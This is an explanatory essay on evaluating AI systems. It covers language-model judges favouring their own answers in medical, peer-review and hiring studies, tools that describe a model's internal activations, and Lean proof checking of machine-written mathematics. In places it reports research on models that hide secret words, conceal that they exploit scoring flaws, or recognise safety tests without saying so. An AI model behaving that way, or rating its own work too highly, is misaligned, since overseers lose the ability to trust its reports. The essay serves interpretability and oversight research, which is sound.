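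Single cells are therefore unreliable. The pooled premium seems less affected, because order decided a similar share of items on the diagonal (42%) and off it (41%) in the four comparisons that the records allowed.

More recent models vary widely in how consistently they judge. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models compare pairs of answers in seven languages, then swapped the order of the answers. On average, the models gave the same verdict in both orders 64.8% of the time, ranging from 31.1% for Qwen2.5-7B to 87.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. They chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, while people did so in 60.2%.

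### Eight models ranking one another's medical answers

In a medical study, language models showed a clear preference for their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, gave eight models 620 questions that practising doctors had asked about patient care. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers from best to worst. The answers appeared in random order, without names.

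The main measure, Answer Rank Bias, compares how different judges rank the same answer. It is the average rank the seven other judges give the answer, minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the others rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +2.

All eight judges had a positive bias. The average was 1.22 places, with a 95% interval from 1.18 to 1.26.

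| Judge | Answer Rank Bias | Rival answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 18.8% |

The last column shows why a simple win rate is misleading. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answers first, but the other judges also ranked them highest. Qwen 3.8 27B usually ranked its own answers near the bottom, but still higher than the other judges did.

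Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so nobody can yet say which judges were most mistaken. But as a group, the judges ranked their own answers too highly. The average place in any ranking of eight answers is 4.5, and the win rates imply that the judges put their own answers in place 3.4 on average.

The judges showed the bias without knowing whose answer was whose. When Ansari and colleagues added the names for 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places.

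### Why the two results can both be true

Averaged over all judges, Answer Rank Bias compares the diagonal of a table with the rest of it, as γ does. The different results are therefore more likely to come mainly from the tasks and the models than from the statistics.

| | Descriptions and summaries | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge compares | one model's text with a person's | eight models' answers |
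| Writer works from | mostly supplied facts | its own medical knowledge |
| Models | released by 2024 | mostly released in 2026 |
| Own-model effect | 1.9 percentage points, possibly zero | 1.22 places out of a possible 7 |

A preference shared by all models can decide the choice between a human text and a model's text, regardless of any finer preferences. When models wrote all eight texts, that shared preference doesn't favor any of them, so the ranking depends on differences between models.

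The medical writers also had to decide what to recommend. Suppose a model believes that a patient with certain symptoms needs a blood test. It will include the test in its answer and, as a judge, mark down answers that omit it. It then ranks its own answer highly because it agrees with the content, even if it has no preference for its own prose. Żatuchin makes a similar point about a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which models read background passages that they or other models had written. The advantage for a model's own passages was 14.8 points, but those passages tended to restate what the model already believed.

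Newer models may also prefer their own writing more strongly. Running both tasks on the same models would help to decide between these explanations.

### When the preferred text is better

A model that answers nearly every question correctly should prefer its own answers most of the time, so a researcher needs independent evidence of quality before calling a preference a bias.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks that a program can check. One set had instructions such as "no commas", and the other had programming problems with tests that the code either passes or fails. The judges received a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria, and decided whether each output met them. Pombal and colleagues then looked only at criteria that an output had really failed and counted how often a judge wrongly passed it. The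 measure of bias is

(share of its own failures that the judge passes) ÷ (share of unrelated models' failures that it passes).

A judge that wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of other models' failures scores 1.5. A judge that wrongly passes both at the same rate scores 1. The calculation leaves out good answers, so they cannot raise the score.

On the programming problems, 8 of 12 judges scored clearly above 1. GPT-5 scored 20, although it was the most accurate judge, with 3% of its verdicts wrong. On the simple instructions, 11 judges scored above 1, but the difference was statistically clear for only two.

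A strong model's mistakes may be so subtle that any judge might miss them, so Pombal and colleagues grouped the outputs by how hard all the judges found them to judge. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and zero in the easiest. Subtle mistakes explain part of its score but probably not all of it. A model that misunderstands a problem while writing code may also misunderstand it while checking the code. It would then rate its own code too highly even without a preference for its own work.

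On the simple instructions, judges were much less biased when they checked criteria in a rubric than when they compared two outputs directly. A majority vote of five models from different companies reduced the bias further but did not remove it.

Other studies with checkable answers are more favourable to the judges. One study in Żatuchin's literature review finds that strong judges mostly prefer their own answers because those answers are right. Another finds no self-preference in four mid-range model families, though it could have missed effects of up to 13 points. These findings are compatible with Pombal and colleagues' results, because a judge can be right in most cases where it prefers its own answer and still be too lenient when that answer is wrong.

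In peer review, differences in the quality of papers can look like favouritism towards machine writing. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, examined more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from machine-learning conferences and used word frequencies to estimate where authors or reviewers had used a language model. At one conference, ICLR, model-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and model-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The apparent preference for model-assisted papers disappeared once the researchers controlled for quality. Model-assisted reviews were more lenient to weak papers of every kind, and more of the model-assisted papers were weak.

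That result concerns reviewers who had help, but *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that language models wrote nearly all of the text in 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, against the conference's rules. *LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated peer review with models as the reviewers and found that they gave higher scores to model-written papers. Human experts who did not know who wrote each paper then compared the 15 pairs of human and model papers with the largest score gaps. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of their judgments and the model's in 33.3%. Since these were the most extreme pairs, the comparison is weak evidence about the average paper.

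### Who gains and loses when models screen job applications

Employers already use language models to screen job applications, and many applicants use them to write theirs. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when both sides use language models. They took ten real job advertisements and 50 real CVs for each, and had 11 models write a cover letter for every candidate. Nine of the models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10, producing 414,000 evaluations.

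Each candidate had 11 letters, so any difference between the scores of one candidate's letters came from the choice of writer, not the candidate's qualifications. When judges saw only the letter, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, and those by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, scored 0.53 below. When judges also saw the CV, the largest advantage shrank to 0.12. The judges rewarded letters that closely matched the wording and content of the advertisement. A close match may improve a letter, but it is weak evidence that the candidate would do the job well.

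Small differences can still matter near a cutoff. Pagan and colleagues had each judge rank the 50 candidates by CV alone, then gave the top 25 letters from one model and the bottom 25 letters from another. Even when the same model wrote all the letters, adding them moved about 2 of the top 25 out of the top half. In the worst combination, with Llama-3.1-8B writing for the stronger candidates and DeepSeek V3.2 for the weaker ones, another 1.8 dropped out. Real applicants would rarely split between models so neatly by strength, so the effect should usually be smaller.

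Strong candidates whose letters came from small local models lost out in this test. Pagan and colleagues treat such models as the tools of people who cannot pay for a subscription. That may overstate the link with poverty, since companies also offer free access to larger models. Neither a rejected candidate nor the employer could tell that the choice of writing tool had mattered.

People who write their own résumés may be at a disadvantage when a language model screens applicants. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés written before language models became widespread and had several models rewrite the opening summary. Each model then chose between its own version and the human one. Xu and colleagues report that the major models had a bias of 67% to 82% in favour of their own version, after adjusting for features such as length, tone and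 similarity to the rest of the résumé. These figures are differences between two probabilities, so a bias of 82% means that the model chose its own summary about 91% of the time. Preferences between two models' summaries were much less consistent.

In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their summaries with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. The judges were given only the summaries, and the advantage would probably be smaller if they read the whole résumé, as it was for cover letters when the judges also had the CV. Neither study followed real hiring decisions.

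Xu and colleagues reduced the bias against human summaries by 17% to 63% by telling the judge to ignore who had written the text, or by adding the votes of smaller models. Choosing a neutral judge is difficult because a model's neutrality can depend on which documents it sees. In Pagan and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.5 Flash was the least neutral of the nine judges when it saw only letters and the most neutral when it also saw CVs. An employer would therefore have to test a model on the same types of documents that it will screen.

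## A language model that describes another model's internal activity

The judges in the hiring tests were given only finished text. Researchers also use language models to describe the numbers that another model computes while generating text.

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, often thousands long, and recalculates that list at each layer before predicting the next token. The numbers it computes along the way are its *activations*. A *neuron* is a unit that computes one of these numbers for each token, called the neuron's activity at that token.

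No person can read these lists of activations directly. The model's next layer normally uses them, and training determined what they represent. Unlike the Mars Climate Orbiter's file, they have no written specification, so a researcher needs another way to test a fluent description of them. The main options are to predict the activity from the description, rebuild the activity from it, or change the activity and observe what the model does.

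### Explaining one neuron at a time

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. Their program repeated three steps for each neuron:

1. GPT-4 received text excerpts with the neuron's activity listed beside each token, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
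2. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activity at each token of ten excerpts. Five came from the texts where the neuron was most active, and five were random.
3. The program scored the explanation by the correlation between predicted and actual activity. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that is active only at "2000" but whose explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". If each word is one token, two short excerpts might score as follows (the numbers are invented).

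| Excerpt | Actual activity | Predicted activity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2000 she bought pizza | 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| From 2000 to 2001 inclusive | 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 10, 0, 10, 0 | 0.61 |

In the second excerpt, the actual values average 2 and the predicted values average 4. Multiplying each word's two distances from these averages and adding the products gives 60. Dividing by √(80 × 120) to adjust for each list's spread gives 0.61.

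According to OpenAI's summary of the work, the team published explanations for all 307,200 neurons, and the vast majority scored poorly. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8, or 0.6% of the total.

They then tested 300 of these high-scoring explanations on new sentences. The neurons were active in only 64% of the sentences that fitted their explanations, and the explanations fitted only 50% of the sentences in which the neurons were active. A neuron with the explanation "days of the week" responded to a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not to one about Thursday. Within this group, explanations with higher scores were not more accurate.

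In the example of the two years, if one excerpt in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts contains it is about 1 in 2,000. So the explanation will almost always get a perfect score, although it is wrong about one of the two years it names.

Successful prediction shows that an explanation fits the neuron's activity on the texts tested, but not what the model uses the neuron for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active at full stops, which the model could be using to prepare for a capital letter or to count sentences.

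### Putting activations into a prompt

A newer method trains a language model to take activations as input and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) do this by training a copy of the target model, the one whose activations they want to read.

Suppose the target model is processing a film review. A researcher saves its activations at three tokens, then gives the oracle a prompt with three placeholders and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the software adds one saved vector at each placeholder:

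h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own vector at the placeholder, v is the saved vector, and ‖ ‖ is a vector's length. The formula scales v to the length of h before adding it, so that activations from different sources have a similar effect. The rest of the oracle then runs as usual and produces an answer in words.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers. The examples were questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that required predicting the tokens just before or after the saved activations. The tests were harder because the answers did not appear in the text.

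One test used 20 models that other researchers had trained to play the game Taboo, hinting at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another test, a model followed a coded instruction in its prompt without revealing it, and the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. Across all four main tests, the oracles did at least as well as the best earlier method of reading activations. On one of them, a simpler method did better without using activations, by having the target model continue a user's message that began "The secret is".

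An oracle that is wrong about four secret words in five is useful mainly for suggesting leads. It also answers when it has little evidence, because it was not trained to express uncertainty. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) partly remedied this by asking the oracle for each secret word ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight attempts agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those answers were right, compared with 46.6% without the filter. Their new training method also raised the oracle's overall score on their own tests from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale where guessing scores zero.

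### Whether the answer comes from the activations

An oracle can answer correctly without revealing anything about the target model. It may reconstruct the visible text from the activations and answer from that, or it may rely on its own knowledge as a language model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They use "privileged" to mean information that is available from a model's internal state but not from its text.

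They studied a forerunner of the oracles, mostly using Llama 3.1 8B as both the target and the describing model. The first two controls in the table used six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses, and the other two used invented people with invented attributes.

| Control | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Give the describing model the text instead of the activations | 64%, the same as with activations |
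| Reconstruct the text from the activations, then answer from the reconstruction | 64%, against 61% with activations |
| Teach facts about invented people to the target model only | 0% |
| Teach such facts to the describing model only | 12–45%, depending on the question |

The factual questions are therefore a poor test, since a model can answer them just as well without activations. This does not prove that the describing model ignored the activations. The results with invented people are stronger evidence against the method. It could not report facts that only the target had learned, and it reported facts that the target had never learned. A faithful description would have scored zero on questions about the latter.

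Karvonen and colleagues replied with a similar experiment. They taught target models random facts about 100 invented people, gave the targets only a name, and asked an oracle about that person's tastes. Neither the text nor the oracle's training contained the answers. Oracles for three openly available models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a model without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. These rates are low, but neither of Li and colleagues' alternative explanations accounts for them. The targets may have stored the facts poorly, since they answered over 80% of open questions about these people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

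Another control keeps the text identical and changes only the target's internal state. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) gave the Qwen 3 32B model maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact. They looked for phrases that appeared in its working on both kinds of problem, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle received the activations from these phrases and gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases.

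They also tried removing the activations. They had asked an oracle built from Qwen what Qwen was concealing about topics the Chinese government censors, and the oracle revealed censored information more readily without activations than with them. Its answers apparently came from what it had learned as a copy of Qwen.

Other controls suggest that activation readers do more than reconstruct the text. When Jakkli and colleagues shifted Qwen's activations slightly towards talking like a pirate, its text hardly changed. A model that read only the text did not detect the shift, but the oracle did. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), three Taboo models with different secret words processed the same text, and a describing model gave a different answer for each. A reader that only reconstructed the text would have given the same answer each time.

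Describing models may detect a strong or lasting change in a target more easily than a passing state, such as whether a problem lacks a fact, which would reconcile these results. The results also depend on the choice of measure. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "no" whatever the question. On one test for flattery, this made an oracle right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But when they compared the probabilities it gave to "yes", a case with flattery ranked above a case without it 83% of the time. The test with identical phrases compared only final verdicts, so it could have missed smaller differences in probability.

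### Rebuilding the activations from the description

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, test a description of an activation vector by trying to reconstruct the vector from it. One model, the verbalizer, receives a single activation vector and describes it in a few short paragraphs. A second model, the reconstructor, computes a vector from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstructed vector is close to the original, while the reconstructor learns to reconstruct vectors more accurately from the descriptions.

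The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) ÷ (average squared error of always guessing the average vector).

If always guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the fraction of error eliminated is 0.7. This fraction reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models.

This method doesn't need questions with known answers, so it can reveal things that nobody thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. The descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker long before it produced any Russian. These descriptions led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

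The verbalizer and reconstructor correspond to the sender and receiver in Skyrms's signalling game, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) analyses them as a case of emergent communication. If the verbalizer always wrote "dog" for cats and "cat" for dogs, and the reconstructor had learned the same swap, the reconstruction could be perfect even though those descriptions were false.

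Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training objective does not require readable or truthful text. To keep the descriptions readable, they first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting from that style. They also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the two models were probably not relying on exact wording. These tests would not detect swapped meanings, because if the models used "dog" to mean another animal, the French translation would preserve the swap.

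Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can identify an activation without describing it correctly, much as a shelf number identifies a library book without revealing its subject. Rebuilding the activation from the description shows only that the description contains enough information to pick out that activation.

The descriptions make many false claims about the text the model was processing, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as the reconstructions improved. The false claims are often close to the truth, such as a claim that a passage about Korean records names a specific historical source when it doesn't. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual claims were true.

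In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found clearer evidence that reconstructions can improve while descriptions become less useful. They trained verbalizers for the small model Qwen3-8B and tested the descriptions at intervals. All the scores rose at first, but with further training the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written or which method the model had used for a maths problem, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Adding a short final phase that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but using the same rewards and penalties throughout training made them vague.

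### Changing the activity and observing the effect

The third test is an intervention. A researcher changes the activations and checks whether the model's output changes as the description implies. Suppose a neuron's description is "years". The researcher gives the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but replaces the neuron's activation with its value from the prompt "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001.

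Huang and colleagues ran swaps like this on groups of neurons that GPT-4 had explained in similar terms. On most tasks, the neurons selected by their explanations had no more effect than randomly selected ones. Neurons whose activity closely tracked the concept had a much larger effect. This suggests that the model's neurons carried the concepts, but GPT-4's explanations were poor at identifying which ones.

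Researchers can also confirm an explanation by changing the model's internal activity. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers had found internal activity that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with activity for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. Such work takes a lot of human effort for each prompt, so researchers want automatic descriptions.

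Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the reconstructor to make interventions easier. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and rebuilt a vector from both the original and the edited description. They added the difference between the vectors to the model's activations. At a suitable strength, this made the model end the second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

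Adding "mouse" to a description might just make the model more likely to produce that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. Opus 4.6's instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward, and when the user asked for an odd number, the model almost always gave an even one. When the researchers edited the description to indicate that even numbers brought a penalty, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. The behaviour was fragile and did not appear to be reproducible through Anthropic's public service.

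An intervention shows that the altered activity influences the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues go further and interpret the second experiment as evidence of what the model believes about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activity might instead represent the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, since either would respond to the edit in the same way.

The same disagreement affects a test that matters for AI safety. A model might recognise a safety evaluation and behave better because of it, without mentioning this. The descriptions pointed to such recognition in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned it. More realistic prompts generally lowered the rate, and shifting the activations towards or away from awareness of testing moved it in the expected direction. This is good evidence that the descriptions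 track some difference between tests and ordinary use, but the model might be representing either that the prompt is a test or only that it looks artificial.

### What a description adds to the transcript

Even a true description may add nothing to what an investigator can learn from the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B for the historical period of a book excerpt, the age group of a blog's author and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the questions, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. This is a good answer to Li and colleagues' text-only control, because the same model was tested with each kind of input. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an investigator with a stronger model might not need the descriptions for questions like these.

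Predicting behaviour is a harder test. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from language models and measured how edits to the prompt affected them. In one case, renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed whether a model misstated the function's range. They counted an edit as mattering if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not mattering if it changed the frequency by 15 or less. Agents that could use activation-reading tools predicted these results no better than agents that only read the transcript.

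The tools did help in a different kind of investigation. Anthropic's researchers studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it did so. Automated investigators with natural language autoencoders could find the root cause of this behavior without the model's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. The verbalizer was a copy of the model under investigation, so some of the information may have come from the verbalizer's own weights and not from the activations. That would matter little to an investigator who wants to know what the model has learned, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the verbalizer reads activations.

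An investigator should still compare the descriptions with other evidence. In the supply-chain experiment, an auditor did better with raw documents than with agents' reports. A description of activations is also a report, and it may be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust themes that recur across several tokens more than single details, and they check their findings with other methods.

An oracle may also fail to mention a concept that is present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between concepts that are absent and concepts that the oracle cannot put into words. In a post about the experiments, its authors report that an oracle trained on top of a Taboo model very rarely recovers that model's secret word. A likely reason is that the oracle inherits the model's training never to say it. Karvonen and colleagues built their oracles from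 the original model, before it was trained to keep a secret, and an investigator with access to an earlier version could do the same.

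## Machine-written proofs read by a proof checker

When a language model writes a proof in a formal language, a fairly small program can check every step. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it. This test is stronger than the partial ones researchers have for descriptions of a model's activations, which can read well and still be false.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open mathematical problems. A little under half came with code that a proof checker could check. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

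### How Lean checks a proof

Most of that code is written in Lean, a *proof assistant*, which is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls Lean the most popular such language among mathematicians and values it mainly for Mathlib, its large library of mathematics that Lean has checked.

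The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* includes a small theorem: if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true. Here is one way to write it in Lean.

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the statement, in which ∧ means "and". The assumption, named h, is "p and q", and the conclusion is "q and p". The second line is the proof. In Lean, a proof of "p and q" is a pair of proofs, one of p and one of q, written here as h.left and h.right. The proof of the theorem is a new pair with the two in the opposite order.

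The part of Lean that makes the final decision is called the *kernel*. It checks this proof as follows:

1. The assumption h is a proof of "p and q", so h.left proves p and h.right proves q.
2. The conclusion is "q and p", so the first item in the new pair must prove q and the second must prove p.
3. The first item is h.right and the second is h.left, so the kernel accepts the theorem.

If the second line were ⟨h.left, h.right⟩, it would give a proof of p where the statement requires a proof of q, and Lean would reject it.

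People rarely write long proofs in this form. For this theorem, a writer can replace the second line with the command `grind`, which searches for a proof and passes any it finds to the kernel. The kernel should reject a wrong step, whether it came from a bug in the search program or a language model's guess. The MIT lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describe the design as "a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms".

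In this pipeline the language model is the producer, the Lean file is the message and the kernel is the consumer. Unlike the grocer's supplier, which needed outside evidence to tell a true 6 from a false one, the kernel can check the message by itself. A proof's validity depends only on the statement, the proof and the rules of the logic, and the kernel has all three. This check also lets strangers work together. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, and Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, likens the mathematician to a manager who lays out a project while people around the world fill in the missing proofs.

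### What a reader still has to trust

Every proof starts from axioms, which are statements that the system accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones, including one that makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. A writer can add more axioms, and can also write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. Lean treats `sorry` as another axiom, so a theorem can appear proved when a file it depends on has a gap.

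The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* sets out four checks, each of which covers problems that the one before it can miss.

| Check | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Double blue tick in the editor | The kernel accepted the proof, taking the imported files as given |
| List of axioms | Neither the theorem nor anything it depends on has a gap or an extra axiom |
| lean4checker | The stored proofs pass when the kernel checks them again, so no code simply bypassed it |
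| Comparator | The proof also matches a statement that the reader supplied separately |

The reference distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit flaws in the system. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. For high-risk cases it recommends Comparator, which builds the proof in isolation from the rest of the computer. According to the tool's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, a proof that Comparator accepts has the same statement as the reader's version, uses only axioms the reader permits, and passes the kernel's check.

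The kernel is itself a program, and in July 2026 it turned out to have a serious bug. Ramana Kumar, whose company uses a rival proof checker, published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, but Lean accepted it only because the kernel mishandled an unusual kind of definition. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows. The developers released a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report, according to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

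Comparator did not protect against this bug because it used the same kernel. Nanoda, a separately written checker, did not have the bug. But the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes that Kumar also showed how one proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda that its developers had only just fixed. GitHub's pair of sign-in libraries carries the same risk.

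The episode is only mild evidence against checked proofs. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* acknowledges that anyone who reviewed Kumar's file could find the trick, but offers a bet that within a year a false proof of this kind will get past both AI and human reviewers. An ordinary mistake is very unlikely to hit a kernel bug by chance. A model rewarded in training for getting proofs accepted is a greater concern, because it may find such bugs by trial and error.

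### When Lean proves a different statement

Even a perfect kernel checks only the formal statement it receives. Lean has no access to the sentence the mathematician had in mind, so someone has to compare the formal statement with that sentence.

A formal statement can mean something different from what its writer intended, as subtraction in Lean shows. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, with no negative numbers, and Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0. The statement that (n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number n is therefore false in Lean, because the left side equals 1 when n is 0.

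| n | n − 1 in ordinary arithmetic | n − 1 in Lean | (n − 1) + 1 in Lean | Equal to n? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | no |

The statement is true for all three in ordinary arithmetic, but it is false in Lean, so anyone who tries to prove it there will fail and discover the problem. Requiring n to be at least 1 fixes it, as does using Lean's integers, which include negative numbers.

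The same convention can make a statement too easy to prove. Suppose the grocer wants a proof that the stock program never reports a negative number of bottles, and a language model writes the following.

```
theorem never_negative (stock sold : ℕ) : stock - sold ≥ 0
```

Here ℕ stands for the natural numbers. Lean will accept a proof of this, but we learn nothing about the program from the theorem. If the shop has 6 bottles and the program records 10 sales, Lean computes 6 − 10 as 0, while a program using ordinary integers would report −4.

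A theorem can also hold because its assumptions contradict each other.

```
theorem strange (n : ℕ) (h₁ : n < 3) (h₂ : n > 5) : n = n + 1 := by omega
```

Lean accepts a proof that a number equals itself plus one if the theorem assumes that the number is both below 3 and above 5. The command `omega` finds the contradiction between the two assumptions, and anything follows from a contradiction. The theorem is valid but covers no cases, because no number satisfies both assumptions. The conflict is easy to see here, but in a research paper it might lie between two definitions in different files. One useful test is to ask for an example that satisfies all the assumptions, which is impossible if they conflict.

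Some errors in a statement are therefore easier to detect than others. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog that introduces mathematicians to Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Because Lean's natural numbers include 0, the case 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes it false. The statement compiles, but no proof of it will compile. Attempting a proof can thus expose a mistake that makes a statement false, but if the mistake only makes the statement weaker or empty, the proof succeeds and every mechanical check passes.

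### The three withdrawn manuscripts

None of the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew had Lean code. A sign error broke an argument in one of them and also invalidated a construction that the other two relied on.

A proof checker handles this kind of mistake well. If OpenAI's model had tried to write the first proof in Lean, it would have had to find another argument for the faulty step or leave a `sorry`. If the other two proofs had imported the result, their lists of axioms would have shown that gap too. Papers in the release often build on one another. For example, the proof that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other new results from the release.

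The withdrawals are weak evidence that papers with code are more reliable. All three came from a single error, and about 55% of the papers had no code, so a random error would more likely than not have started in one of those. The way the kernel works is a better reason to trust the checked papers. OpenAI made a similar distinction in its release notes, warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

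The reported share of papers with code varies. Xena put it at around 45% in November. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 42% four days after the release in *On mass-produced math*, and Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* gives about a third. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it would add more formal proofs as it obtained them.

Leech and colleagues described the code as complete certificates of correctness, but said nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Xena later found that the code often certified less than a reader might assume. Of 290 results with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had presented the files only as code that went with the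 papers. As with the sign-in documents, a reader should rely only on the part that passed the check, which for the Lech paper is the corollary.

### Who has compared the statements

*Autoformalization* is the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into formal code. The share of files that compile is a poor measure of its accuracy, because a mistranslation can also compile, as the false version of Fermat's theorem does. Judging accuracy requires checking whether the translation kept the original meaning, and people did this in the main cases from 2026.

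| Formalization | Verdict | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 26 textbooks, May | "riddled with errors" | Quanta Magazine, citing a forum for Lean users |
| Anthropic, Fermat's Last Theorem, September | it worked | formalization experts |
| OpenAI, 290 results, October | about 13% omit the main theorem | Xena |
| Axiom Math, four large bodies of work, November | satisfactory | independent experts |

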